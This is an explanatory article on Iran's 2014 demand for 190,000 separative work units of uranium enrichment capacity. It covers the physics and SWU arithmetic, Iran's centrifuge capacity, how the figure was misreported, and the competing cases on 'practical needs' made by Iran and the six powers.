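# Iran's claim to need 190,000 SWU of enrichment capacity, and how civilian need was argued in the nuclear talks

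## Enrichment capacity and the phrase "practical needs"

In July 2014 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that his country needed uranium enrichment capacity of 190,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, about twenty times what it was then running. Iran was negotiating with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (known as the P5+1 or the E3/EU+3) over limits on its nuclear programme and an end to the sanctions against it. In an interim agreement of November 2013 the two sides had accepted that Iran's future enrichment programme should be "consistent with practical needs", but had not settled what those needs were. Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator, told the Middle East news site Al-Monitor (2014) that enrichment capacity was "the hardest single issue" in the talks.

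Following the argument takes a little physics and one formula.

### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear plants, classes uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched uranium (LEU). Weapon designers want 90 percent or more, which is what "weapons-grade" means here.

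The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their very small difference in mass. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge whose rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift outward, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A single machine achieves very little separation, so operators pipe many together in a cascade, sending the richer gas forward to the next stage and the poorer gas back to the one before. *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, 2014), a proposal from four researchers at Princeton University, describes Iran's cascades as sets of 164 or 174 machines.

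The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium. To make weapons-grade uranium, an operator can reconnect the pipes between cascades, a job for which Glaser and colleagues allow two weeks, and feed low-enriched uranium back into the machines. Most of the enrichment work has already been done by the time uranium is suitable for reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 800 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 3.5 percent uranium-235, and fewer than 200 more to reach 90 percent. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, which changes these proportions slightly. Allowing for those losses, the physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer of May 2026, that uranium at 5 percent has already received 71 percent of the work needed to bring it to 93 percent.

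A large power reactor also needs far more enriched uranium than a bomb does. The reactor takes about 20 tonnes of LEU every year, while a bomb takes a few tens of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, once. Holdren estimates that the centrifuges needed to fuel one such reactor could instead do the enrichment for roughly 15 to 30 weapons a year. Much of the dispute over Iran's needs stems from the fact that a plant far too small to supply a power station can be large enough to supply a bomb.

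### The separative work unit

Kilograms of product are a poor measure of what an enrichment plant can do, because a kilogram at 90 percent takes far more effort than a kilogram at 3.5 percent. The physicist Paul Dirac worked out a better one in 1941, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* recounts. He gave every batch of uranium a "value" that depends on its mass and on how thoroughly sorted it is. The separative work of a plant is then the value of everything that comes out, waste included, minus the value of what went in:

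SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xt) − F·V(xf)

V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses in kilograms of the product, the waste and the feed, and xp, xt and xf are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The function V is zero for an equal mix of the two isotopes and grows as the material approaches either pure isotope. Removing uranium-235 from the waste therefore counts as work, as does concentrating it in the product.

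No uranium is lost in enrichment, so the mass of the feed equals the combined mass of the product and waste. The same is true of the uranium-235 they contain. The feed needed per unit of product is therefore F/P = (xp − xt)/(xf − xt), where xp, xf and xt are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, feed and waste.

Suppose a plant is to make 1 kg of uranium at 3.5 percent, from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, leaving 0.3 percent in the waste. The feed comes to (0.035 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or about 7.8 kg, and the waste to about 6.8 kg. The values per kilogram are 3.085 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Before rounding the masses, the sum is

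3.085 + (6.786 × 5.771) − (7.786 × 4.869) ≈ 4.3 SWU.

Producing a kilogram of ordinary reactor-grade uranium takes about 4.3 SWU and 7.8 kg of natural uranium. Holdren gives a figure of 202 SWU for a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 percent with the same 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the waste.

Because V has no units, separative work has units of mass, and engineers also measure it in "kilograms of separative work". The work needed for a particular enrichment job is given in SWU, while a plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can perform in a year. Press reports often leave out "a year", including when they cite Khamenei's figure of 190,000 SWU, which was an annual rate.

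The operator chooses the tails assay, the concentration of uranium-235 left in the waste stream, which is 0.3 percent in the example. At 0.2 percent, a kilogram of the same fuel would take only 6.5 kg of natural uranium but 5.4 SWU, a quarter more enrichment work. Holdren explains that operators decide by price, leaving more uranium-235 behind when natural uranium is cheap and enrichment is expensive. Any estimate of national need in SWU therefore depends on an assumed tails assay, whether or not it is stated.

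Enriched uranium must still be made into fuel, so a country can have enough enrichment capacity and still be unable to load a reactor. In fuel fabrication, a plant turns the enriched gas into solid uranium dioxide and builds it into assemblies designed for a particular reactor. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview* places this step last before the reactor, after mining, conversion and enrichment.

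Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb using its declared plants. It depends on how much enrichment capacity the state can run and what material it starts with. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that one bomb's worth of uranium would be of little use to Iran, which would have to test a device before anyone believed in it. Breakout time also leaves out the work of building the weapon itself. It was still the usual way to judge how dangerous a given number of centrifuges was.

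### What Iran had in mid-2014

Iran enriched uranium at two sites, Natanz and the smaller, deeply buried plant at Fordow. Nearly all its machines were IR-1s, its first-generation centrifuge. Pakistan had used the same basic design briefly and given it up in the mid-1980s, at about the time that Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold it to Iran. A newer model, the IR-2m, stood installed at Natanz but had never run on uranium there at production scale. The inspectors' count for May 2014 appears in the IAEA's *Aplicación del acuerdo de salvaguardias en relación con el TNP* (2014), the Spanish edition of their quarterly report on Iran:

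| Plant and model | Centrifuges | Cascades installed | Cascades enriching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz main plant, IR-1 | 15,420 | 90 | 54 |
| Natanz main plant, IR-2m | 1,008 | 6 | 0 |
| Natanz pilot plant (production area), IR-1 | 328 | 2 | 2 |
| Fordow, IR-1 | up to 2,976 by design | 16 | 4 |

Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was running about 10,000 of them. Most of those running were in the main plant, where 54 working cascades held 9,156 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2015), a Washington group that analyses the inspectors' reports.

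Iran did not publish the IR-1's performance, so outside analysts calculated it from the inspectors' data. Glaser and colleagues used a 96-day period in the winter of 2013–14, when Iran fed 8,345 kg of uranium hexafluoride into about 9,400 IR-1s at Natanz and withdrew 754 kg of enriched gas. That ratio of feed to product fits an enrichment of 3.4 percent and a rather wasteful tails assay of 0.45 percent, which implies about 0.7 SWU per machine per year. Performance appeared somewhat better when Iran was enriching to nearly 20 percent, at between 0.8 and 1 SWU. At about 0.7 to 1 SWU a year, a single IR-1 would need between four and six years to make the kilogram of reactor-grade uranium in the example above. The European consortium Urenco had a machine rated at about 100 SWU a year.

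Ten thousand IR-1s at that output give 7,000 to 10,000 SWU a year, the range that Glaser and colleagues use for Iran's operating capacity. The Arms Control Association's *The Iranian Uranium-Enrichment Challenge*, an editorial written a few weeks before the July deadline, puts it at about 9,000. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* lists 61.5 million SWU a year of capacity worldwide for 2022. Iran's running machines in 2014 would have made up less than 0.02 percent of that.

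Glaser and colleagues put the output of an IR-2m at about five times that of an IR-1. On that basis, all the centrifuges Iran had installed, including the idle ones, could have delivered perhaps 16,000 to 23,000 SWU a year. Khamenei's figure of 190,000 SWU was about twenty times the capacity Iran was operating, but only eight to twelve times the capacity it had installed.

The same capacity looked large when measured against the needs of a bomb. Glaser and colleagues estimate that enriching enough uranium for one weapon from 3.4 percent to 90 percent takes about 1,500 SWU. Iran would have needed three to four months to do this with the machines then running, or about two months if it also switched on its idle IR-1s. The Arms Control Association estimated about six months because it assumed that Iran would start from natural uranium. The estimates differ almost entirely because of the starting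 material and the number of machines switched on. The inspectors recorded that Iran had 8,475 kg of low-enriched uranium in gas form, which would have been enough feed for about six weapons under the assumptions of Glaser and colleagues.

### The wording of the interim agreement

Negotiators concluded the four-page interim agreement, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), in Geneva on 24 November 2013. In the first of its two parts, Iran agreed that for six months it would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, start up its idle centrifuges or install more. In return, the six powers suspended some sanctions and promised no new ones. The second part lists the elements of a final settlement still to be negotiated, including "a mutually defined enrichment programme with mutually agreed parameters consistent with practical needs". The programme was to have agreed limits on the level of enrichment, capacity,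 where enrichment takes place and stocks of enriched uranium "for a period to be agreed upon".

The parties did not specify whose estimate of need would count. The word "mutually" appears twice in the clause, and the plain reading is that both sides had to accept the number, so either could refuse the other's. The parties set up a Joint Commission to monitor the near-term measures and deal with problems that came up, and they gave the IAEA the task of verification. They did not ask either body to assess how much enrichment Iran required, and they named no method for doing so.

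The parties also attached no year to the need, although the amount of capacity Iran needed depended heavily on the date. Glaser and colleagues describe Iran's near-term needs as "relatively modest". Its one power reactor, at Bushehr on the Gulf coast, ran on Russian fuel under a contract that was due to expire in 2021. Glaser and colleagues estimate that if Iran then chose to fuel the reactor itself, it would need about 100,000 SWU a year, more than ten times its operating capacity. Estimates of need for 2014 and 2022 could therefore call for very different plants, even with the same reactor. The length of the final settlement might have indicated which date to use, but the parties had left that open as well. They had agreed only that when the settlement ended, Iran would be treated like any other state without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which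 such states forgo the bomb. The special limits and any test of need would then lapse.

It was also unclear whether Iran had a practical need to enrich uranium for Bushehr if Russia would sell it fuel for as long as the reactor ran. The same list of elements provides for international cooperation on "modern light water power and research reactors" and on "the supply of modern nuclear fuel". Both sides could use this in their arguments, because imported fuel reduces how much a country has to enrich at home, while new reactors from abroad increase how much fuel it needs. The negotiators did not say whether imported fuel should be subtracted from the need created by new reactors.

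Both governments could agree to the phrase "practical needs", and at that stage this was probably its chief merit. As the talks on a final settlement were about to open in Vienna in February 2014, Einhorn (2014) warned in *Avoiding Stalemate in the Iran Nuclear Negotiations* that the parties might lock themselves into widely divergent positions. By September they were very far apart. According to Crisis Group's *As Iran talks resume, it's time to play 'Let's Make a Deal'* (2014), the United States and its partners held that fewer than 2,000 IR-1s would cover Iran's requirements, provided that Russia went on supplying Bushehr. Two thousand IR-1s provide at most 2,000 SWU a year. Khamenei's figure was nearly a hundred times that, and each side could point to technical assessments. The negotiators used "consistent with practical needs" again in the final deal, the *JCPOA* (2015).

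The interim agreement took effect on 20 January 2014. Its first step was to last six months, renewable by mutual consent, so the negotiators were working towards 20 July. Khamenei gave his figure on 7 July. On 15 July, US Secretary of State John Kerry and Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, acknowledged in Vienna that significant gaps remained (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2014). The deadline passed without a settlement, and the parties extended the interim agreement to 24 November, a year after they had concluded it (IAEA, 2014).

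## Iran's case for capacity based on future reactors

Khamenei gave his figure on the evening of Monday 7 July 2014, in a speech to government officials in Tehran. President Hassan Rouhani was in the audience, and the negotiators were in Vienna, thirteen days from their deadline. Khamenei usually spoke about the talks in general terms, but *Iran's Leader Reveals Nuclear Secrets* (HaghighatNejad, 2014) recounts that he opened this speech with a proverb about threatening a man with death so that he will be glad of a fever, and then gave numbers.

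Khamenei said the six powers had started at 500 SWU, had moved to 1,000, and now wanted Iran to be content with 10,000, about what its 10,000 old centrifuges already produced. Iranian officials put the need at 190,000. He added that this need might not arise this year, or in two years, or in five. Translations of the end of that sentence differ. Al-Monitor's *Chief of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization clarifies nuclear needs* has him calling 190,000 SWU "the final need of the country", while The Iran Primer's *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014) has "our absolute need", and most news agencies also used "absolute". A final need is the size a programme reaches when it has finished growing, which a government can wait for, while an absolute need sounds non-negotiable.

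A French summary from Khamenei's office, Leader.ir's *Audience accordée aux responsables de divers appareils administratifs et militaires* (2014), gives the need as "at least" 190,000 SWU and omits the remark about two or five years. Someone who read only that summary would have taken the figure as a minimum and a present demand.

### How SWU became centrifuges

Most reporters were unfamiliar with the separative work unit, and Khamenei had just equated 10,000 SWU with 10,000 machines. The next day Reuters' *Khamenei urges Iran to boost enrichment capacity* (2014) misquoted him as asking for 190,000 centrifuges. RIA Novosti's *Iran Supreme Leader Says Tehran Needs 190,000 Centrifuges for Nuclear Program* (2014), which relayed a report by the French agency AFP, made the same mistake. So did Iran's own English-language daily, the Tehran Times, in a story excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's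 press digest *Leader* (2014). *Khamenei wants more enrichment* (2014), an AFP story of 9 July in the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula, had the unit right but still had the date wrong.

| Version | Amount | When Iran would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Monitor | 190,000 SWU | perhaps not this year, nor in two or five years |
| Reuters, 8 July | 190,000 centrifuges | perhaps not this year, nor in two or five years |
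| RIA Novosti, from AFP, 8 July | 190,000 centrifuges | "in two to five years" |
| The Peninsula, from AFP, 9 July | 190,000 SWU | "in two to five years" |
| Leader.ir, French summary | at least 190,000 SWU | no date |

The error about the date was probably the worse of the two. Iran would have needed between 190,000 and 270,000 IR-1s to reach 190,000 SWU a year, so the mistaken headline was roughly right for the only model Iran was using. But "in two to five years" wrongly placed the need between 2016 and 2019, when Russia would still be under contract to fuel Bushehr. This made a claim about the next decade seem like a demand to start building at once.

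Ali Akbar Salehi, head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the state body that runs the nuclear programme, corrected this on 8 July. He told the news agency ISNA that Iran measured its needs in SWU, and that the number of centrifuges required depended on the model (*Iran needs 190.000 enrichment SWUs for N. plant annual fuel*, 2014). Iran would need about 63,000 centrifuges at 3 SWU each, 19,000 at 10 SWU, and fewer than 8,000 at 24 SWU.

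The middle figure matched the number of centrifuges Iran had already installed, but none of those machines came near 10 SWU. In a television interview the same day, summarised in Iran Watch's *Iran's Atomic Chief Outlines Country's Enrichment Need in TV Interview* (2014), Salehi rated the IR-1 at less than 2 SWU, the IR-2m and IR-4 at nearly 6, and the newer IR-6 at 10. ISNA's quotation of Salehi implied that Iran already had a 24 SWU machine, while the translation in The Iran Primer presents it as hypothetical. Specialists quoted in The Guardian's *Iran needs greater uranium enrichment capacity, says Ayatollah Ali Khamenei* (2014) said the ambition sounded far-fetched. Iranian technicians had struggled for years with the IR-2m, whose theoretical output was below 7 SWU.

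Salehi's correction made the request sound smaller but did not change the capacity Iran wanted. A plant of 190,000 SWU can do the same amount of enrichment whether it has 8,000 machines or 200,000. The Guardian pointed out that if Iran switched to more powerful centrifuges, Western governments would insist on far fewer of them. The negotiators seem to have understood this already, since a source close to the talks told HaghighatNejad that they were working in SWU rather than numbers of machines.

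Salehi also gave the date that Khamenei had left open, saying Iran would need the capacity in about eight years, when the Russian contract for Bushehr's fuel had run out. He said the figure also allowed for two smaller reactors: the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes, and a heavy-water reactor under construction at Arak. He later told a television audience that Iran was enriching 2.5 tonnes of uranium a year and needed at least 30, according to Tasnim's *Iran Needs 30 Tons of Enriched Uranium A Year*.

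### The reasons for making fuel at home

A week after the speech, on 14 July, the semi-official website NuclearEnergy.ir published a long report on Iran's practical nuclear needs. FDD's *Khamenei’s Ominous Nuclear Infographic* (2014), from a Washington think tank hostile to the Iranian government, describes the site as "believed to be run by the Islamic Republic". The report includes a calculation of 190,738 SWU a year for Bushehr and several reasons why Iran should do the work itself, which the Iran Primer's *Iran’s Practical Nuclear Needs* summarises. Together with Iranian officials' statements elsewhere, these reasons make a more serious case than the headlines about centrifuges suggested.

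Iran's case starts with a plan for electricity. In February 2014, Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, argued in Al-Monitor's *How much nuclear power does Iran need* that working out Iran's practical needs required first deciding which mix of energy sources would best sustain its economy. Iranian officials told him that repeated studies had favoured nuclear power. The earliest he mentions is a 1973 study, under the Shah, in which the Stanford Research Institute concluded that Iran would need 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power.

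Iran still had a 20,000-megawatt target in 2014, with 8,000 megawatts due by 2025. Under Iran's argument, "practical needs" covers the fuel for reactors a government has decided to build, since it would make little sense to build the reactors first and look for fuel afterwards. But forty-one years after the Stanford study, Iran had only one power reactor, of about 1,000 megawatts. If reactors are delayed by decades, so is any need for enrichment based on them.

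Iranian officials also claimed enrichment as a right. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep their commitments not to acquire or spread nuclear weapons. Iran had long read this as covering uranium enrichment for fuel, and DefenceTalk reported it making that argument in 2005. The article does not mention enrichment, and the United States held that it gave no specific right to enrich. In any case, the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching in 2006.

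This dispute mattered less by 2014 because the interim agreement provided for some enrichment in Iran under a final settlement. *Reading Between the Red Lines*, a Brookings commentary from October 2014, describes the wording as a formula that Tehran could claim acknowledged its rights. Article IV did not help determine the amount, since it applies equally to a state that wants 2,000 SWU and one that wants 2 million. Once Iran had accepted "practical needs" as the test, it had to show how much it needed and when, and it based that argument on its experience with suppliers.

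NuclearEnergy.ir's first example of failed foreign supply was Eurodif, a European enrichment consortium. Iran owned 10 percent of it and, by the site's account, never received its share of the output. The site's most recent example was the Tehran Research Reactor, for which foreign governments refused to supply fuel in 2009, so Iran had to make its own. Khamenei had given the same account in April, in an address to the AEOI that The Iran Primer reproduces. He said that a deal for the fuel was in its final stages when the Americans blocked it, and that Westerners then laughed at the claim that Iranian engineers could make the fuel plates themselves. He said the engineers made them ahead of time.

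In the Western version of the 2009 episode, the United States, France and Russia offered to provide the fuel if Iran first sent most of its low-enriched uranium abroad, and Tehran backed away from the terms. In 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to accept a similar exchange, but Washington turned it down because Iran's stock had grown. Khamenei evidently had this second attempt in mind, since he spoke of American promises to a South American country.

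Some delays had less to do with politics. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* records that work on supplying Bushehr was delayed for two years because Iran was reluctant to return the used fuel to Russia without payment.

The most direct reply to the argument from experience came from Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA. In *Uranium Resources*, a September 2014 note for Harvard's Belfer Center, he wrote that no disruption of fuel supply in the nuclear industry's history had led to a loss of electricity. Neither of Iran's examples contradicts him. Bushehr delivered no power until 2011, so the loss of Eurodif's uranium did not shut down any power plant, and the Tehran reactor does not generate electricity. Still, Iran had twice failed to get fuel it wanted. The record Heinonen cites also comes mostly from utilities on good terms with their suppliers, so it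 is weaker evidence about a country under sanctions.

For anyone persuaded by the events of 2009, the two refusals were a good reason to let Iran keep some centrifuges, but hardly any reason to accept the much larger plant Khamenei wanted. NuclearEnergy.ir put the Tehran Research Reactor's needs at 830 SWU a year, less than half a percent of 190,000. The centrifuges Iran was running in 2014 could already supply about ten times what the reactor needed, and Khamenei wanted about twenty times their capacity.

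NuclearEnergy.ir argued for a large enrichment plant rather than a small one by citing the cost of idle reactors. Most of the cost of a nuclear power station is in building it, so the owner keeps paying even when it isn't running. Citing an estimate by Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton University, the site warned that Iran, which had one reactor at the time, would lose $4 billion a year from a cut in fuel supply once it had 20, or $200 million per reactor.

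The sum also fits badly with the request. If Bushehr alone would use up 190,000 SWU, as the site calculated, the other 19 reactors would still run on foreign fuel, and $3.8 billion of the $4 billion would still be at risk. Fueling all 20 domestically would take nearly 4 million SWU. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) similarly found the 190,000 SWU figure odd, because it was too high for Bushehr on independent estimates and much too low for the five to 20 reactors that Iranian officials talked about.

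NuclearEnergy.ir answered that Iran needed the experience. Engineers who had run one industrial enrichment plant and made the fuel rods for one power station could make fuel for another if a foreign supplier later cut it off. The site therefore treated industrial-scale enrichment as a goal in its own right, even if Iran imported the fuel for all its additional reactors.

The strongest part of Iran's case seems to be that building enrichment capacity takes years. This explains why Iran pressed in 2014 for capacity that, by its own account, it would not need until after 2021. In 2006, according to Reuters, Iran was testing a few hundred centrifuges. By 2014, all its installed machines together could have delivered only about a tenth of 190,000 SWU. At that pace, Iran could hardly wait until the Russian contract ran out to build the rest.

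An unnamed US official rejected industrial-scale enrichment, telling reporters on 3 July that it "isn't anything that's under consideration", according to the Inter Press Service analysis *Khamenei Remarks Show Both Sides Maneuvre on Enrichment* (2014). Western officials said that Iran could buy cheaper and better fuel from Russia and elsewhere, and so did not need to enrich at home. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former US State Department official at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, told The Guardian that it would be "terribly unsafe" to run Bushehr on fuel made in Iran. These objections are about whether Iran should ever supply Bushehr, and they do not refute the point about lead time, which holds for any country that has decided to fuel its own reactor.

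Heinonen also objected that Iran was short of natural uranium, the first requirement for a self-sufficient fuel supply. According to the AEOI's own data, Bushehr needed 160 tonnes a year, while the country's two milling sites produced about 70. With the additional reactors Iran planned, the need would rise to at least 590 tonnes in 2020 and 1,230 in 2035. The two sites had about 1,000 tonnes of recoverable uranium, a little over six years' supply for Bushehr alone. This uranium was also expensive, at $80 to $130 a kilogram when the world price was $63.

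Heinonen argued that a government that could not buy enrichment would probably have the same trouble buying uranium. Members of Iran's parliament had raised a similar doubt in 2003, when they believed that domestic ore would meet only 15 to 20 percent of a single reactor's needs. By that estimate, Iran would still have depended on foreign sellers with a 190,000 SWU plant, importing natural uranium instead of finished fuel.

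Tehran had more at stake than fuel. NuclearEnergy.ir warned against reducing the programme to something "symbolic and meaningless", which would in effect scrap a fuel cycle that employed thousands of scientists. Trita Parsi, head of the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group in Washington, told The Guardian that Iran wanted to reclaim its dignity in the face of what it saw as bullying, and that the number of centrifuges had come to stand for the 35-year conflict with the United States. If he was right, an offer of cheap Russian fuel could not have given Iran everything it wanted.

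### What Khamenei wanted from the figure

People in Vienna argued more about the speech's timing than its reasoning. Several diplomats told Reuters that it had surprised the Iranian delegation, which one of them described as "taken aback", and two Iranian sources agreed. A Western intelligence analysis seen by Reuters concluded that Khamenei had not coordinated his remarks with the negotiators and meant to cut off their ability to bargain by telling the world that they had no mandate to compromise on enrichment. A relative of Khamenei described his purpose more favorably, saying that he had wanted to state his red lines in public so that neither side could misunderstand them.

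A fair amount of evidence supports this reading. Khamenei had said the previous December that he would leave the details to the diplomats. Zarif had told members of parliament that he would not reveal the contents of the talks even if they impeached him, and now Khamenei had disclosed some of them. Earlier in July, officials on both sides had said that Iran was reducing its centrifuge demands to well below the level Khamenei named. RIA Novosti put Iran's earlier position at 50,000 machines and mentioned reports that Iran had privately offered to accept fewer. A diplomat in Tehran suggested to Reuters that Khamenei would most like the talks to be extended, because he did not want to share power with a president who had secured a deal.

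*Tough Talk from Tehran*, an Arms Control Association bulletin written in the days after Khamenei's speech, judged that he had said nothing new and set no new red lines. Iranian officials had been saying for weeks that their fuel needs would grow after 2021. Fitzpatrick agreed that the negotiators had said the same in private, but thought that saying it publicly "boxes in the negotiators".

Brookings went further in October, questioning whether the negotiators had ever been more flexible than their leader and finding no hard evidence that they had. Rouhani had ruled out yielding on enrichment from the start of his presidency. A split between a stern leader and reasonable diplomats was also useful to Iran, since the diplomats could refuse a compromise and still appear to bargain in good faith. This is a good objection to the intelligence analysis as Reuters quotes it, because the delegation's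 surprise shows only that Khamenei had not warned his team, not that the team had been about to give way.

Other observers thought 190,000 SWU was an opening bid. Gareth Porter noted in his IPS analysis that the figure was nearly twice the Princeton group's estimate for Bushehr. He thought both sides had made demands they knew were unacceptable so that they could trade them away later. An offer of 500 or 1,000 SWU also looks like such a bid. It would have left Iran with a tenth or less of the capacity it was running, and the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, had said in June that the West wanted to cut the number of centrifuges to "several hundred". King's College London likewise suggested that Khamenei might be stating a position that he expected the other side to negotiate down.

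In June 2018, three years after the final deal, Khamenei ordered the AEOI to prepare for 190,000 SWU, according to The Iran Primer. Negotiators normally drop an opening bid once a deal is done, so his order makes it hard to treat the number as a bluff, though he may still have been willing to compromise on when Iran would reach it.

The third reading, which is also Porter's, is based on the date. By placing the need more than five years off, Khamenei left his negotiators free to accept a low limit in the meantime. Parsi noticed the same opening, and also that Khamenei had attributed the number to his experts rather than setting it himself. The American position left some room too. The official who ruled out industrial-scale enrichment on 3 July also said that, after a long agreement ended, what Iran built would "of course be their choice". If Iran's need began in 2021, limits that ended before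 then would cause no dispute, but limits lasting about twenty years, as Einhorn said Washington wanted, would cause a serious one.

Iran's next proposal best fits this third reading. Within days of the speech, Zarif offered to hold enrichment at "our current levels" for a time and to take steps that would make the enriched uranium harder to use in a weapon. Current levels meant roughly 10,000 SWU, the amount Khamenei had accused the other side of trying to impose. His complaint makes sense if he objected to 10,000 SWU as the programme's permanent size, but not as its size for the next few years.

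It is less clear that anyone had offered Iran 10,000 SWU. The source who spoke to HaghighatNejad said that Khamenei's numbers were exactly those the Americans had proposed, and a European negotiator found their accuracy "astonishing and worrisome". But Western officials were still telling reporters that they wanted Iran to cut down to a few thousand centrifuges, and Wendy Sherman, the senior American negotiator, had said two days before the speech that Iran must end up with a fraction of the centrifuges it was running. The other side may only have discussed the level that Khamenei described as its demand. If so, Zarif's offer was further from an agreement than it looked from Tehran.

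Khamenei's figure soon became hard to abandon at home, whatever he had intended. Parliament endorsed it within days, according to FDD's *Khamenei's Expanding Nuclear Redlines* (2014). Abbas Araghchi, Zarif's deputy in the talks, wrote on Twitter that the leader's trust was the team's greatest asset and promised not to retreat from any of Iran's nuclear rights.

### The 11 points of October 2014

In the second week of October, a few days before a new round of talks, Khamenei's website published an infographic of 11 points for the negotiators to observe. Bender (2014), in *As Deadline Nears, Khamenei Lays Out Impossible Red Lines for Nuclear Talks*, gives all of them in English. Some concern the programme itself: nuclear science must not stop or slow down, research and development must continue, no one may bargain over what Iran has achieved, and Iran must keep Fordow, which "the enemy is not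 able to destroy". Others concern the conduct of the talks: the delegation should accept nothing the other side tries to impose, ministers should do the negotiating, the nuclear question should be the only subject, and the country's basic needs should not wait on the outcome. The points also include having normal relations with the IAEA and seeing no point in dealing with the Americans while they remained hostile.

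The remaining point was 190,000 SWU. Bender translates it as the country's "final needs", while Al Arabiya's *Khamenei issues ‘red lines’ ahead of nuclear talks* (2014) gives "the absolute need". This continued a disagreement among translators from July.

Brookings observed that the infographic only collected what Khamenei had said over the past year. FDD traced five of its points to a similar graphic from the spring and concluded that Iran was adding red lines as the talks went on. Both are right, because the capacity figure came from Khamenei's July speech, after the spring graphic. In that speech he had said that Iran might not need the capacity for five years or more, but the October infographic gave only the quantity. It therefore left out the open timetable, in which some readers had seen room for compromise.

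Iranian officials continued to say when Iran would need the capacity. In the autumn, the Washington Post reported that the two sides were narrowing their differences over centrifuges. Senior Iranian Foreign Ministry officials denied this through the news agency Fars and insisted that 190,000 SWU was the leader's red line, according to the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva. On 24 November, the day the extended deadline expired, Salehi said that Iran would need the capacity "within the next eight years".

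## The six powers' case for limits based on present need and bomb risk

The six powers counted only what Iran would need while the agreement lasted, so they excluded Bushehr, which Russia was fuelling. They also feared that a plant large enough to fuel Bushehr could enrich uranium for a bomb before anyone could intervene. Einhorn, who had left the State Department in 2013, made much of the public argument. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, credits him with making some of the official American thinking public (Hibbs (2014), in *Revisiting Enrichment for Bushehr*).

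### What Iran needed in the near term

In February 2014 Einhorn distinguished "the actual needs of a realistic program" from "the hypothetical needs of an aspirational one". He counted Iran's target of 20,000 megawatts as aspirational and wrote that most foreign experts thought Tehran had made the number up to justify a large enrichment plant. He doubted that Iran would be running a power reactor of its own design within 15 to 20 years. Any reactor it bought from Russia could come with Russian fuel.

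Bushehr had a stronger fuel guarantee than the ten-year contract that Iranian officials kept citing. Kimball and Davenport's *Iran's Claims About Its Practical Needs for Uranium Enrichment* quotes the 1992 agreement under which Russia undertook to complete the reactor. Article 5 commits Russian organisations to supply finished fuel assemblies "for the entire lifespan of the nuclear power plant". The Arms Control Association pointed out that Russia therefore had to keep supplying fuel after 2021 unless Iran chose not to renew the contract. On this reading, Iran would need 190,000 SWU only if it turned down the Russian fuel.

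Einhorn expected Iran to answer that it could not trust Russia. He called this a "gratuitous insult" to the country that had built Bushehr in defiance of international pressure and had insisted on an exemption from UN restrictions to fuel it. He also suggested storing several reloads of finished fuel inside Iran, which seems the better reply, since stored fuel would protect Iran for some years even if Russia changed its mind. Stored fuel would not satisfy Iranians who objected to dependence itself. Einhorn answered them in *An Open Letter to the Iranian Negotiating Team*, published on an Iranian website in August 2014, with the examples of South Korea, which imported all its enriched uranium, and the United States, which for nearly two decades had met half its reactor fuel needs with uranium from dismantled Soviet weapons.

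Setting Bushehr aside left only research reactors, which need far less enrichment. The Iran Primer gives Iran's figure for the Tehran reactor, and the other figures are estimates by Glaser and colleagues.

| Research reactor | Enrichment needed (SWU a year) | Position in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran Research Reactor | 830 | running, with fuel in stock for at least a decade |
| Arak, if converted to 5 percent fuel | 750 at 10 megawatts of heat, 1,500 at 20, 3,000 at 40 | under construction |
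| New light-water reactor near Shiraz, 10 megawatts of heat | about 1,500 | in design |

Iran had designed the Arak reactor to run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment but leaves a good deal of plutonium, the other bomb material, in the used fuel. Arak appears in the table because converting it would reduce the plutonium risk but create a small need for enriched uranium.

A converted Arak at 20 megawatts and the Shiraz reactor would together need 3,000 SWU a year, which about 3,000 to 4,300 IR-1 centrifuges could supply. Einhorn's suggestion of about 4,000 IR-1s falls within that range. But Iran spoke of building perhaps four or five research reactors. Glaser and colleagues note that this would give it more high-power research reactors than any other state without nuclear weapons. Four new reactors, Arak at full power and the Tehran reactor would together need about 9,800 SWU a year,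 roughly the capacity Iran was already running.

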